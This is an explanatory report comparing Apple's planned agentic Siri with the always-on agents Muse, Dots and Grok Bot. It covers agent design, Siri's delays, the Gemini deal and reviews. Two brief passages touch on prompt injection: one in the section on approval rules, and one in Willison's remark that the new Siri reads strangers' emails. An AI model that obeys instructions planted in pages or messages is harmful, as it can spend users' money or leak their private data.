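# Apple's Plan for an Agentic Siri Compared with Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots and Grok Bot

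## What an always-on agent is and why Siri was compared with three of them

Siri is the assistant Apple builds into the iPhone and its other devices. On November 8, 2026, Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg, reported that Apple wants Siri to move toward what three newer products already did: Dots from OpenAI, Muse from Meta, and Grok Bot from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Each of these products keeps working toward a goal the user gives it after the conversation has ended.

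According to 凤凰网's *苹果AI计划曝光* (2026), a Chinese account of Gurman's newsletter, he said all three could keep track of goals, decide what to do next and carry on without a separate command for each step. He called one of them only "Grok", which is also the name of SpaceXAI's chatbot. MacDailyNews' *Apple explores agentic AI for Siri so it can finish tasks* (2026) identifies it as Grok Bot and mentions unnamed "others", so the three were only some of the agents on the market. Meta also uses the name "Muse" for its models, such as Muse Wonder, but Gurman was comparing Siri with the agent.

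The dates help explain why Siri was compared with the three agents. Apple announced Siri AI, its rebuilt Siri, with iOS 27 in June 2026, before any of the three was available. SpaceXAI released Grok Bot in beta on August 11, Meta launched Muse on September 8 and OpenAI launched Dots on September 29. By November, people were comparing Siri AI with these products, even though they did a different job.

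John Ternus has been Apple's chief executive since September 1, 2026. Craig Federighi runs software, and he has also been responsible for AI since the former AI chief, John Giannandrea, left in late 2025 (Rechsteiner, 2026, in *Bericht*). In a closed-door meeting, Ternus pressed Federighi to go faster, according to a passage of Gurman's newsletter that the blogger Reece (2026) reproduces.

### Chatbot, assistant, agent, always-on agent

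Companies and reporters use these words loosely. In September, OpenAI's *Introducing dots* called the product "always-on agents"; by December, its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* called dots "proactive personal assistants". Siri's label has changed even more. In the spring of 2026, Cult of Mac quoted Gurman as saying that Apple's goal was a "systemwide AI agent". In May, according to Gizmodo's *Siri's Total Chatbot Makeover Is Imminent With iOS 27*, he reported that Apple envisioned the new Siri as something like an "always-on agent". In June, Apple (2026) introduced it as an "assistant". Someone relying on these labels could conclude that Apple had already built what Gurman reported in November that it wanted to build.

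A more dependable way to tell these systems apart is to look at what each one does once it has replied.

| Kind of system | What it does with a request | What it does after its reply |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Answers in words | Nothing. Any action is left to the user |
| Assistant | Answers, or carries out the action the user asked for | Waits for the next request |
| Agent | Works out the steps of a task and takes them | Stops when the task is finished or stuck |
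| Always-on agent | Does the same for a goal that it keeps | Holds on to the goal and starts work again by itself when there is something to do |

ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes chatbots as able to answer questions and find information but not to act for the user. An agent can handle the whole job. Given a coworker's email, for example, it could in theory read the message, work out a suitable answer and send it. Older assistants fall between the two because they can act, but MacDailyNews describes most voice assistants, including the current Siri, as handling one request with one response or action and then waiting.

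It is harder to say when an agent becomes always-on, but OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in 2025, helps show the difference. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* describes a system that used its own virtual computer to complete complex tasks on the user's instructions and asked permission before consequential steps. It was clearly an agent, but Isa Fulford, who helped build it, says in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet* that "every agent task is initiated by the user". She hoped later versions would act without being asked.

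An agent that works for longer still has that limit. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026), automated tasks in OpenAI's Atlas browser tended to stop after a few minutes, but OpenAI promised that ChatGPT Work, released in July 2026, could work on a project for hours. A system that works on an assigned project for six hours and then stops is still an agent in the sense of the table. An always-on agent might spend only ten seconds each morning on a goal from last month, but it decides for itself whether the morning's news calls for anything more. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, makes the same distinction among OpenAI's products. ChatGPT gave answers, ChatGPT Work took on long jobs, and Dots stay around after the user closes the chat.

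### The parts of an always-on agent

Suppose a user writes to an agent, "Watch my deliveries. If one is going to be late, find a new date that suits me." A washing machine is due on Thursday. On Tuesday evening, while the user is at the cinema, the shop sends an email moving the delivery to Friday. An agent needs seven parts to handle this.

The agent must first have a stored goal, a record of the user's instruction that remains after the conversation ends. This one is a standing goal, which the agent keeps until the user cancels it, because there will be other deliveries after the washing machine. MacDailyNews gives the examples of the status of a refund, updates on a project and a weekly summary. OpenAI uses the phrase "ongoing responsibilities" and gives the example of watching for apartments that fit a budget.

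An always-on agent also needs memory, because a language model retains nothing from one run to the next unless the surrounding software saves it and puts it back into the model's input. In the washing machine example, the agent needs the order number, the promised date, the fact that the user works away from home on Fridays, and a note of what it has already reported. Without that note, it would report the same delay every hour. Memory also has to follow the user between apps. Keverenge reports that a dot carries its context across ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Teams.

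The third part is the trigger, which starts work without anyone typing anything. It can be a schedule, an incoming message or a change on a web page, and some triggers catch a problem sooner than others. OpenAI added message triggers to ChatGPT Work in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, scheduled tasks can use webhooks, which are notices that one service sends another as soon as something changes. The supported events include a new Gmail message, a message in a Slack channel and activity on a GitHub pull request (a proposed code change). With a webhook, the shop's email could start the agent immediately.

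Most web pages send no such notice, so an agent has to visit them at intervals and look for changes. It may therefore notice a change almost a full interval late. ChatGPT's free users can have three active scheduled tasks, each running at most once a day. A task that checks the shop's page every morning could miss a delay for almost 24 hours, which may be too late for a delivery on Thursday.

An always-on agent starts from a goal and has to work out what is worth watching. Having a trigger is not enough to make a webhook task of this sort an always-on agent, because the user says beforehand which event to watch for and what to do about it.

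That is the business of the planning loop. The software gives the model the goal, the relevant memory and the news that set it off, and the model picks a next step. The software carries out the step and returns the result, and the model picks again. On Tuesday evening the loop might go as follows:

1. Read the shop's email and match it to the washing machine.
2. Open the tracking page to confirm the new date, Friday.
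3. Check the calendar and find that the user is away on Friday.
4. Look at the shop's other delivery slots and find one on Saturday.
5. Ask the user whether to take it.

Nobody wrote this list in advance. If the calendar had been free on Friday, the agent should have sent a short message and stopped after step 3. Meta describes the same process for Muse in the statement that ABC News quotes. The user shares a goal, and Muse helps develop a plan and then "advances the work on its own".

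Each of those steps needs a tool, and the two main kinds are app connections and browsers. An app connection gives the agent a defined way into a service such as a mailbox or a calendar; dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to Keverenge. For everything else, the agent can use a browser to read pages and fill in forms as a person would, but order pages and delivery slots usually require a login. In ChatGPT Work's browser, the user enters the password, which the model never sees, and the site may then stay signed in for later tasks, according to OpenAI. Staying signed in is important for an agent that works at night, when nobody is there to log in again.

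A phone may be off, short of battery or out of range, so an always-on agent usually runs on a cloud computer, a virtual machine in a data center with its own browser and files. Muse runs on a dedicated one that also holds the user's data, and each dot has its own. The cloud computer replaces the user's own machine, which would otherwise have to stay on. Alexander Embiricos, who leads OpenAI's enterprise product team, said his wife had begun leaving her computer on all night so that her agents could keep working, according to *OpenAI подолав шлях від чат-бота до інструменту кодування та особистого помічника* (Сизов, 2026).

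The story also shows that the machine can be outside a data center, as long as it stays awake. In February 2026 a MacDailyNews columnist proposed that Apple sell a small always-on box for the home, and the site repeated the idea under its report on Gurman's newsletter. Running the machine costs money wherever it is. OpenAI at first limited Dots to its Pro subscribers, whose plans start at $100 a month. When Ortiz (2026) asked why in *Dots opens up*, chief executive Sam Altman answered that the feature is compute-intensive and that a limited start would show how people use it. On December 2 OpenAI extended Dots to the cheaper Plus plan and credited efficiency gains.

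The last part is the approval rule, a setting that determines which actions the agent may take alone and which need the user's consent. Commonly, the agent may read information on its own but needs consent to act on it. According to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, dots can review connected apps and run scheduled checks between conversations, but this unprompted work is read-only. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and begins a refund request once the user approves.

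In the delivery case, the agent only reads information in steps 1 to 4. Taking the Saturday slot changes something in the world, so the agent stops and asks, and it must be able to resume when the user leaves the cinema two hours later and answers yes. Deciding which steps need consent is a design problem. An agent that asks at every step is little more than a notification service, but if it rarely asks, a misreading or a prompt injection can cost the user money. Prompt injection is text in a page or message that the agent wrongly obeys as an instruction.

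### Why a better model is not enough

Suppose Siri had a perfect model but none of these parts except tools. On Monday the user asks whether the washing machine will arrive on time, and Siri checks and correctly says yes. On Tuesday the shop emails about a delay, and Siri does nothing. Improving the model would not fix this, because a model computes only when a program sends it input, and in a product that only answers requests, the program does that only when the user asks something. To learn about the delay from Siri, the user would have to ask again on Tuesday night, which they would have little reason to do unless they already suspected one.

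A mediocre model with all seven parts starts up when the email arrives. It may misread the date or choose a bad slot, but the user still hears about the delivery. Whether any work happens between requests depends on product design, meaning the software and rules around the model, and model quality determines how well that work goes.

OpenAI's staff have come close to saying this about their own product. In an interview reported by Сизов, Embiricos said that much of what dots do was already possible in Codex, the company's coding tool, but took the user more effort. He described the work on Dots as largely a matter of presentation and feel, with little new technology. One change was to replace many separate conversations with a single one. OpenAI (2026) made a similar point in July when it introduced Presence, a product for business agents, saying that reliable agents require "more than a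 model". OpenAI has products to sell and Embiricos runs a product team, so he has some reason to credit the product work. Still, his Codex example is specific, and if people could already assemble most of a dot from an existing tool, they were not waiting for a better model.

The model still matters, because an agent working unsupervised has more chances to make a mistake in a longer job. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and never catches its own mistakes, it will finish a 20-step job without error about 36% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure is 82%. These numbers are only an illustration, since real agents can notice some errors and try again, but the way errors accumulate may be why always-on agents became practical products only once models were good. The model also affects cost. Samir Ahmed, who led the work on Dots, told Ortiz that OpenAI could offer them to more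 people because models had become better and more token-efficient, meaning they process less text to do the same job.

Commentary on Siri often fails to separate the strength of its model from its ability to start work without being asked. Quintet (2026), in *Apple's New CEO Isn't Satisfied With Siri's AI Progress*, calls Siri AI "woefully underpowered" beside Muse and Grok Bot, which could mean that its model is weak, that it lacks a trigger and a stored goal, or both. Reece expects Apple's license for Gemini, Google's family of models, to let Siri "leap forward along with Gemini" in 2027. Better Gemini models should give Siri better answers and fewer failed actions, but Apple itself has to build the trigger that starts Siri when the shop's email comes in on Tuesday evening.

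## How Apple's promised Siri slipped from 2024 to 2026 and came to use Google's Gemini

Apple promised much of Siri AI two years before it announced the product. On June 10, 2024, at WWDC, its yearly developer conference, the company introduced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for the iPhone, iPad and Mac, and said Siri would gain three abilities. Apple (2024) gave an example request for each. Personal context would let Siri answer "When is Mom's flight landing?" by finding the flight details on the phone and checking them against live tracking. Onscreen awareness would let a user who had just received a friend's new address say "Add this address to his contact card." Siri would also take hundreds of new actions inside apps, such as sending Malia the photos from Saturday's barbecue.

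The examples were hard, although none of this would have made Siri an always-on agent. For the flight question, Siri has to work out who Mom is, find one message among thousands, pick out the flight number and look it up with a tracking service. A mistake at any step gives a wrong answer.

Apple said that Apple Intelligence would arrive in beta that fall and that some features would follow over the next year. In the body of the press release, Apple wrote that Siri "will be able to" take the new actions, but it was less careful in a picture caption, where it wrote that Siri "can now" take them.

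### The postponement of March 2025

Apple then advertised the new Siri with the iPhone 16, which went on sale in September 2024. *Delayed Siri Features Settlement* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a MacRumors report that the ads ran for several months before Apple withdrew them. Apple withdrew the ads because it had to postpone the features on March 7, 2025.

Apple announced the delay in a statement to a few journalists, which John Gruber printed in full in Daring Fireball's *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* (2025). A spokeswoman first listed what Siri had gained in the previous six months, including typed requests and a link to ChatGPT. She then said of personal context and actions in apps, "It's going to take us longer than we thought to deliver on these ..." She gave no reason for the delay, but said Apple expected to release them "in the coming year".

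A week later, Gurman reported on a leaked internal meeting at which Robby Walker, then in charge of Siri, blamed the delay on the quality of the features. In the passage Willison (2025) quotes, Walker said the technology worked properly only between two-thirds and 80% of the time. At those rates, someone who made five such requests a day would see one or two fail. Some failures would be harmless, but Siri might send the barbecue photos to the wrong person.

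The day after the postponement, Simon Willison, an independent software developer, wrote that he had a hunch the delay was about security. The new Siri would read private data, carry out actions, and take in emails and texts from strangers, which he called the worst possible combination for prompt injection. Apple has not given this as a reason, and Walker's figures are enough to explain the delay without it.

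### Version one and version two

Apple gave its own explanation at the next WWDC, on June 9, 2025. On stage, Craig Federighi said only that the work "needed more time to reach our high-quality bar" (Fortune, 2025). He said much more afterward in an interview with two technology editors, one of whom, Ulanoff (2025), describes it in *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence*.

Federighi said Apple had been working on two versions of Siri's architecture. Version one was running before the 2024 conference, and the videos Apple showed there came from it. He said Apple had "high confidence" in it and expected to release it by December 2024 or, failing that, the following spring. For months, engineers improved its search and extended it to more App Intents, the programming interface apps use to declare actions Siri may carry out. The quality still fell short, and in the spring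 of 2025 Apple dropped version one and moved to version two, which Federighi called "a deeper end-to-end architecture".

He was less clear about how the two versions differed. He said version one was "sort of half" of version two, and that Apple was now extending the new design across all of Siri to make it more "homogeneous". He seems to have meant that version one joined a new system to the old Siri, with each handling part of the work.

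The connection between the old Siri and the new system can fail even when each works on its own. Suppose a user says, "Wake me two hours before Mom's flight lands." The old Siri can set the alarm, but finding the flight needs the new system. Software has to detect that the request needs both, get the landing time from the new system and pass it to the old one in a form it accepts. More training on flights or alarms would not fix a fault in that handover, which may be why months of improvement were not enough. This is an interpretation, since Federighi did not describe the connection in this detail, but it is consistent with what he said and with Walker's failure rates.

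Bloomberg gave a harsher account of version one. Nover's *Apple faces false advertising lawsuit over AI promises* cites its report that the technology was a "barely working prototype" when Apple began promoting it in the fall of 2024. Federighi and Bloomberg's sources may have been describing the same software, since a system that fails one request in three can still perform well in a video, where the makers choose the requests and can film them again. Apple's confidence that it could turn such a system into a product within about six months is hard to defend.

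By June 2025 version two was running inside Apple, but Federighi said it was not yet good enough to release. He would not give a date until people outside the company could try it. Apple confirmed only that "the coming year" meant 2026.

### New managers

Apple had already told employees on March 20, 2025, that Mike Rockwell, who had led the development of the Vision Pro headset, would take over Siri and report to Federighi. *Why Apple made changes to Siri leadership* (Nusca, 2025) summarizes a Bloomberg report that Tim Cook, then chief executive, had lost confidence in the ability of John Giannandrea, the head of AI, to turn the company's research into products. Apple did not say this publicly, but it did take Siri away from Giannandrea, which is consistent with the report.

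Giannandrea kept the rest of his job until December 1, 2025, when Apple (2025) announced that he was stepping down and would retire in the spring. Apple divided his organization among three executives. Amar Subramanya joined as vice president of AI under Federighi, in charge of Apple's models, machine learning research and AI safety work, and the other teams went to senior executives Sabih Khan and Eddy Cue. Cook thanked Giannandrea, while Bloomberg's *Apple AI Head John Giannandrea to Leave After Chaotic Stint* (2025) called his tenure "tumultuous" and noted that Apple had entered generative AI two years after ChatGPT made it famous.

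Subramanya came from Microsoft. He had previously spent 16 years at Google, where his last role was head of engineering for the Gemini assistant. Six weeks after his appointment, Apple and Google announced that Apple would build on Gemini. Apple had tested suppliers before choosing, so his hiring probably did not cause the deal, but he knew the technology Apple was about to adopt.

### The false-advertising case

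Customers sued over the ads within two weeks of the postponement. The *Settlement Agreement* (2026) dates the first filing to March 19, 2025, though some press accounts date the main case, *Landsheft v. Apple*, to 2024. The plaintiffs accused Apple of false advertising and unfair competition for promoting a Siri that iPhone 16 buyers did not get.

According to the Washington Examiner's *Apple reaches $250 million settlement with customers over AI capabilities*, the National Advertising Division of the Better Business Bureau had similarly found that the words "available now" in Apple's ads gave buyers the impression that the updated Siri would be ready at launch. Apple replied that nearly two dozen Apple Intelligence features were available and that it had said from the start that others would come later. Apple's June 2024 press release supports the last point, but a buyer who had seen only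 the ads would not have known it.

In May 2026 Apple agreed to a $250 million settlement, as Fortune (2026) and others reported. It denies any wrongdoing, according to Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy, one of the plaintiffs' law firms. The settlement covers people who bought an iPhone 15 Pro, 15 Pro Max or any iPhone 16 in the United States between June 10, 2024, and March 29, 2025. Levine (2026) writes in *Apple Intelligence Settlement* that they can claim $25 per device, or up to $95 if few people claim. The Next Web puts the number of eligible owners at roughly 36 million, so the fund could not pay even $25 each if a third of them claimed.

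Miller (2026), in *Apple Siri settlement*, reported on July 24 that a judge had approved the deal. After claims had opened, AARP's *How to Claim Up to $95 From Apple’s $250 Million Settlement* described it as still awaiting final approval, so the approval Miller reported must have been preliminary. Claims close on December 21, 2026. GadgetBond's *Apple Siri AI settlement could pay $61 per iPhone* (2026), from late November, gives an expected payment of at least $61 per device in 2027, which would mean claims for about four million devices at most.

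This settlement does not resolve a separate shareholder lawsuit. In June 2025 Eric Tucker filed a proposed class action alleging that false statements about the new Siri had hurt Apple's stock price, according to MacTech (2026).

### The agreement with Google

On January 12, 2026, Apple and Google announced a "multi-year collaboration" in a joint statement (Google, 2026). The next generation of Apple Foundation Models, the models behind Apple Intelligence, would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" and would help power "a more personalized Siri coming this year". Apple said that after careful evaluation it had found Google's technology to be the most capable foundation.

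Neither company disclosed the price, and neither has confirmed the figure of around $1 billion that TechBriefly (2026) repeats from earlier reports. TechBriefly also writes that Apple had tested technology from OpenAI and Anthropic and, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the agreement is not exclusive. Olson (2026) makes the main objection to the deal in *Apple is handing AI power to its rival Google*, arguing that Apple risks relying too much on a competitor and giving it leverage. Google has less leverage if Apple is free to use another supplier, although changing the models under a finished product would take time.

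One month later, Tsai wrote a blog post titled "Gemini-Powered Siri Features Delayed". Apple and Google had promised the new Siri only for 2026, so a delay within that year did not break their public commitment.

In June 2026, Apple described five models "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Their size is measured in parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

| Model | What it is for | Where it runs |
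|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | Simpler requests; 3 billion parameters | On the device |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | Expressive voices and better dictation; 20 billion parameters, of which 1 to 4 billion work at a time | On newer devices with enough memory |
| AFM 3 Cloud | General requests that are too hard for the device | Apple's servers, on Apple's chips |
| ADM 3 Cloud | Making and editing images | Apple's servers, on Apple's chips |
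| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Complex reasoning and "agentic tool use" | Google's data centers, on Nvidia chips |

Reporters disagree about how much of these models is Gemini. According to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026), Subramanya said Apple used proprietary data to train the four models that run on its chips and "refined" them using outputs from Google's best Gemini models. In this technique, called distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate a larger model's answers to many questions, which gives it some of the larger model's ability without containing any part of that model. Hindustan Times' *Inside Apple's AI architecture*, based on the same briefing, instead describes models that Google made for Apple.

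Subramanya's account deserves more weight because he runs the work and was specific about the method, but it covers only four models. He said the quality of AFM 3 Cloud Pro was "similar to Gemini frontier models", which does not explain where the model came from. Federighi told reporters that Apple uses none of the models Google deploys to its customers. That would still be true if Cloud Pro were a version of Gemini that Google had made for Apple alone. The Next Web goes further and writes that the rebuilt Siri runs on a custom Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters in Google's cloud. Apple says only the hardest requests go there.

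Apple built much of the technology around the models itself. Its researchers developed the method that lets AFM 3 Core Advanced fit on a phone by keeping the whole model in storage and loading only the parts a request needs. Apple also built the orchestrator, which reads each request and decides which models, data and app actions to use. For current events, Siri AI relies on Apple's World Knowledge Service and does not use Google Search as its foundation. Apple has since agreed to pay several news publishers to use their reporting in Siri's answers, according to The Information's *Apple Pays Publishers From a Revenue Pool*.

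### What Google can see

Apple and Google both say that Google cannot see what users ask. The protection comes from Private Cloud Compute, a system Apple introduced in 2024 to process requests on servers without storing them. Until 2026 it ran only on Apple's own hardware. Ars Technica's *Apple says its AI is still private* attributes the change to capacity, since running Siri AI on its own servers would have required Apple to build data centers on a scale it has so far avoided.

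When a request needs Cloud Pro, the user's device first checks the server in Google's building. It sends data only if the server is running software that Apple has approved with a cryptographic signature. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes Google's side. The processors keep the data encrypted even while they work on it, in an area isolated from the rest of the machine, and Google's staff have no special access to the running system. Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of the Google hardware involved, to make it harder for anyone to slip in an altered machine. The server keeps none of the user's data after it replies.

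These are the companies' own descriptions of their system. Apple promises to publish the software so that outside researchers can inspect it, which gives the claims more substance than an ordinary privacy policy. In June 2026, however, the protections in Google's cloud were incomplete, and Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes them as "gradually ramping" up over the summer.

### How much of the gap Gemini closed

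Apple had a weak model to replace. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), a paper by outside researchers, tested the server model that Apple used before its agreement with Google. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge, Gemini 3 Pro was ahead by 16.7% to 22.8%, and the gap was wider on a harder version of the test. The researchers did not know how the testers of the other models had worded their questions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

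The new models are clearly better than the old ones. In Apple's tests, human graders preferred the answers of AFM 3 Cloud for 64.7% of prompts and those of its 2025 predecessor for 8.7%. Cloud Pro raised overall satisfaction with text answers by roughly another 10%. But the graders were Apple's own, and they compared only Apple's models. When *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* (2026) appeared that summer, Apple had published no results on standard benchmarks. The evidence that Apple has caught up with Google is therefore Subramanya's remark about Cloud Pro, which handles only a minority of requests.

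Part of Siri's improvement comes from version two of its architecture, which Apple had running seven months before the joint statement. If many of the failures came from the connection between the old and new systems, removing it would have helped with any model.

A stronger model helps Siri interpret what the user means, choose the right message and put the steps of a task in order. It can also reduce the work that apps have to do. Willison (2026) points out that models can now read what is on the screen, so Siri no longer needs custom code from every app to identify what the user is looking at. These models were much less mature in June 2024.

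For other things, Siri still depends on the apps. It can search the contents of a third-party app only if the developer connects that app to Spotlight, Apple's search system. Cassinelli notes that some apps hold types of data that Siri AI cannot interpret until the developer describes them, and that an action declared through App Intents normally has 30 seconds to finish. Each developer who wants more time has to write code to request it.

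Private Cloud Compute servers keep nothing between requests, so they cannot hold the goal and memory that an always-on agent needs. Apple would have to store those on the user's devices or in another service such as iCloud, where it already syncs Siri conversations.

### The announcement of Siri AI

Apple announced Siri AI on June 8, 2026. It again offered personal context, onscreen awareness and actions across apps, which it had first promised on June 10, 2024. Some of the examples were also similar. Siri could now find a restaurant that a friend had recommended in a message, much like the 2024 example of finding a podcast recommended by someone named Jamie. Federighi had told the editors in 2025 that version two wasn't a fresh start, but Apple now described Siri as "rebuilt from the ground up".

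This time developers could try the software on the day of the announcement, and Apple promised users a beta later in the year. Willison thought the features looked feasible with current technology but, remembering 2024, he kept to a policy of "I'll believe it when I see it".

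## What Siri AI can and cannot do

Apple released Siri AI on September 14, 2026, with iOS 27 and the matching updates for its other devices, but still labeled it a beta. *Siri AI Ships (But Still Beta)* (Tsai, 2026) collects the launch text and the first reviews. In one review, Andrew Cunningham of Ars Technica notes that users can leave the beta and go back to the old assistant, which Apple now calls Siri Classic.

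Siri AI answers questions using the web, finds things in the user's messages, mail and photos, and takes actions in apps. It also drafts and edits text almost anywhere the user types. Apple says that in Mail and Messages it can match how the user normally writes to a particular person, such as using short bullet points for a manager. A Siri mode in the iPhone's camera app gives nutritional information about a plate of food and, in the United States, can split a bill with friends.

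### Releases, languages and devices

| Date in 2026 | Release | What changed for Siri AI |
|---|---|---|
| June 8 | First developer beta of iOS 27 | Developers could try it, after a waitlist |
| July | First public beta | Anyone with a supported device could try it |
| September 14 | iOS 27.0 | General release in English, still labeled a beta |
| October 26 | iOS 27.2 | French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish |
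| November 3 | First developer beta of iOS 27.3 | More actions in Apple's apps, and a preview of custom actions in any other app |

Apple's list of news about Apple Intelligence has no items about Siri AI between September 14 and October 26. If the 27.1 update changed Siri, Apple did not announce the change there.

The waitlist applied to the first developer beta. According to iDrop News' *Siri Finally Grows Up*, people who installed that beta initially got a Siri that looked and behaved as it had in iOS 26. Apple then gave them access to the new Siri gradually, presumably to protect its servers. Some features took even longer to become available because the device first had to build a semantic index, which lets software search the user's data by meaning as well as by exact words. Apple also limits use of the features that need its servers. Thurrott's *Apple Reveals New Siri AI and Other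 Software Updates* (2026) reports higher quotas for subscribers to iCloud+, Apple's paid storage plan.

In October, Apple promised to add traditional Chinese, Norwegian, Turkish and Vietnamese to Siri AI by the end of the year (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Siri AI Adds Languages*). That would make ten languages, while Apple Intelligence as a whole supported 16 in June. The six still missing are simplified Chinese and five languages spoken mostly in the European Union: Danish, Dutch, German, Italian and Swedish. Apple may have left these six for last because it could not offer Siri AI to most of their speakers.

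Apple said in June that it was still working through regulatory requirements in mainland China. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest technology platforms to open themselves to competitors, for its decision to leave Siri AI off the iPhone and iPad in the EU. At the time, it still expected to offer Siri AI there on the Mac, Apple Watch and Vision Pro. By October 26 it had also excluded the watch, probably because a watch needs a supported iPhone nearby to use Siri AI. According to *Apple's Worldwide Developers Conference 2026* (codemeetai, 2026), developers in China and the EU still get the programming tools, so a company in Berlin can prepare its app for Siri AI even though its customers there cannot use it on their phones.

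Siri AI runs on the iPhone 15 Pro, the 15 Pro Max and every iPhone from the 16 onward. It also runs on Macs and iPads with an M1 chip or later, the iPad mini with an A17 Pro chip, the Vision Pro and recent Apple Watches. The more expressive voices and better dictation need Apple's larger on-device model, which in June required an iPhone Air or 17 Pro, an M5 Vision Pro, or a recent iPad or Mac with at least 12 gigabytes of memory. HomePod speakers still lacked Siri AI in September, although MacRumors reported that their new software contained the underlying system.

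Apple Intelligence also takes up a lot of storage. Howard Oakley, who writes about the Mac, estimated that it needs between 10 and 30 gigabytes on a Mac, and more likely near 30.

### How a request becomes an action

Apple's launch text gives the example of a user who is looking at a favorite team's website and asks Siri to find the upcoming home games and add them to the calendar. If the user also says, "and text the first date to my brother," the request uses most of the system. The order of steps below is reconstructed from Apple's description of the components.

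1. The user starts Siri by saying "Hey Siri", pressing the side button or swiping down from the top of the screen.
2. The orchestrator reads the request. It has to work out that the games are on the page in front of the user, that "my brother" is someone to look up, and that the job involves both Calendar and Messages.
3. Onscreen awareness supplies the content of the page. Personal context searches the Spotlight index, which holds the user's own data, to find out who the brother is.
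4. A model separates the home games from the away games and turns each one into a title, a date, a time and a place.
5. The orchestrator looks for matching actions in what Apple calls the App Toolbox, apparently a catalogue of the actions that apps offer to Siri.
6. Calendar creates one event for each game, and Messages sends the text.
7. Siri reports the result and waits for the next request.

In step 6 Siri uses App Intents rather than finding and pressing the "add" button in Calendar. For each action that Siri may take, the app's developer writes an intent, which names the action, lists the information it needs and contains the code that carries it out. The developer also describes the app's entities, the things it holds, such as events, notes or bookings. An intent to create an event might need a title and a start time. If the model has found both, the app can create the event without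 anyone touching the screen.

Redesigning an app's screen does not break Siri's actions, as it could for an assistant that operates the app by sight. But Siri can do only what the developer has declared. According to codemeetai, App Intents is the only way for Siri to reach another company's app. If the developer of a shop's app never wrote an intent for cancelling orders, Siri cannot cancel one, even if the user can do it in the app with two taps.

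As Viticci (2026) explains in *Siri AI's Evolution Is Both Surprising and Obvious*, Siri AI supported a limited set of app types at launch, through schemas that Apple had prepared. A schema is a standard form for a common action, such as drafting an email. Developers had to fit their app's action to one of these schemas, because an intent of their own design was not enough. Siri could already send a message in WhatsApp or play a book in Audible. Apple promised that Siri would "soon" draft an email in Microsoft Outlook, search for homework in Notability and add a restaurant to the travel app Tripsy.

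The model in step 4 usually runs on a server. Cunningham writes that Siri mainly uses AFM 3 Cloud, the general-purpose model on Apple's own servers, and that most requests fail when he turns off the internet connection. Relying on a server may also be why some simple commands have become slow. Nick Heer of the blog Pixel Envy complains in *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal* (2026) that Siri takes several seconds to pause audio playing on the same device. He thinks it should be instant, and remembers the old Siri as at least a little faster.

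According to Apple, Private Cloud Compute protects what the phone sends, and the Spotlight index and the App Toolbox work entirely on the device. In the example, the server should therefore need only the request, the text of the team's page and perhaps a contact's name, while the rest of the user's mail and messages stays on the phone. The server keeps nothing after it replies, so if the user then asks, "What about the away games?", the phone has to send the relevant part of the conversation again.

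These protections cover Apple's system but not the other apps and services Siri sends data to. Once Siri passes a message to WhatsApp, WhatsApp's rules apply. Users can also turn on ChatGPT as an extension, and their requests to it go to OpenAI.

### What reviewers found

In June, RedShark News described forums full of complaints about the early betas, including slow results, disappearing queries, misunderstood requests and lost conversations. Later in the summer, the blog post *The New Siri AI* still reported bugs but called Siri "reliably intelligent" and good enough to replace other chatbots for the writer's everyday use.

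David Pogue, a technology journalist, tested the released version most systematically, running 125 tests to see how often it got things right. He called it a "life changer" that could replace most Google searches and most conversations with ChatGPT or Claude. One failure was a food request involving Farmer's Fridge, which sells salads from vending machines. In the summary that Heer quotes, Pogue wrote that Siri "doesn't always get it right" but was an enormous advance in efficiency and precision. Heer agreed that it was "*really* capable software now". His main difficulty was remembering that Siri could now do things it had often failed to do over the previous 15 years.

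Federico Viticci of MacStories was more critical. In his review of iOS 27, which Tsai quotes, he called Siri AI's models "subpar compared to the competition" and said he could not see it replacing ChatGPT for anything beyond a simple factual question. He and Pogue disagree less than this suggests, because Viticci also found Siri AI "perfect" for easy questions, such as the age of an actor in a film he was watching, and no longer needed ChatGPT for them. *The New Siri AI* likewise gives the example of a trivia question. Most questions people ask a phone may well be this easy, so a weaker model could replace most uses of a chatbot and still fail on hard questions.

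He came to like Siri AI because it could do things in Apple's and other companies' native apps that no outside agent could, although the actions were simple and the results sometimes imperfect. MacStories had similarly said of the July beta that Siri AI was intelligent enough for routine tasks across the whole operating system, whereas Claude and ChatGPT were extremely intelligent inside their own apps. Ivan Mehta of TechCrunch, who had used Siri for little more than timers and alarms, now repeatedly gave it complex requests and asked it about what was on his screen.

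A user cannot easily tell in advance which actions will work. *Siri AI keeps on improving* (Six Colors, 2026) quotes Viticci, who wrote two months after the release that it had always been "a bit unclear what would work and what would break" inside apps. The schemas would cause this uncertainty, because Siri can use only apps whose developers have adopted the right schema. Two apps may look alike and do the same job, but if only one has the schema, the user has to try a request to find out which.

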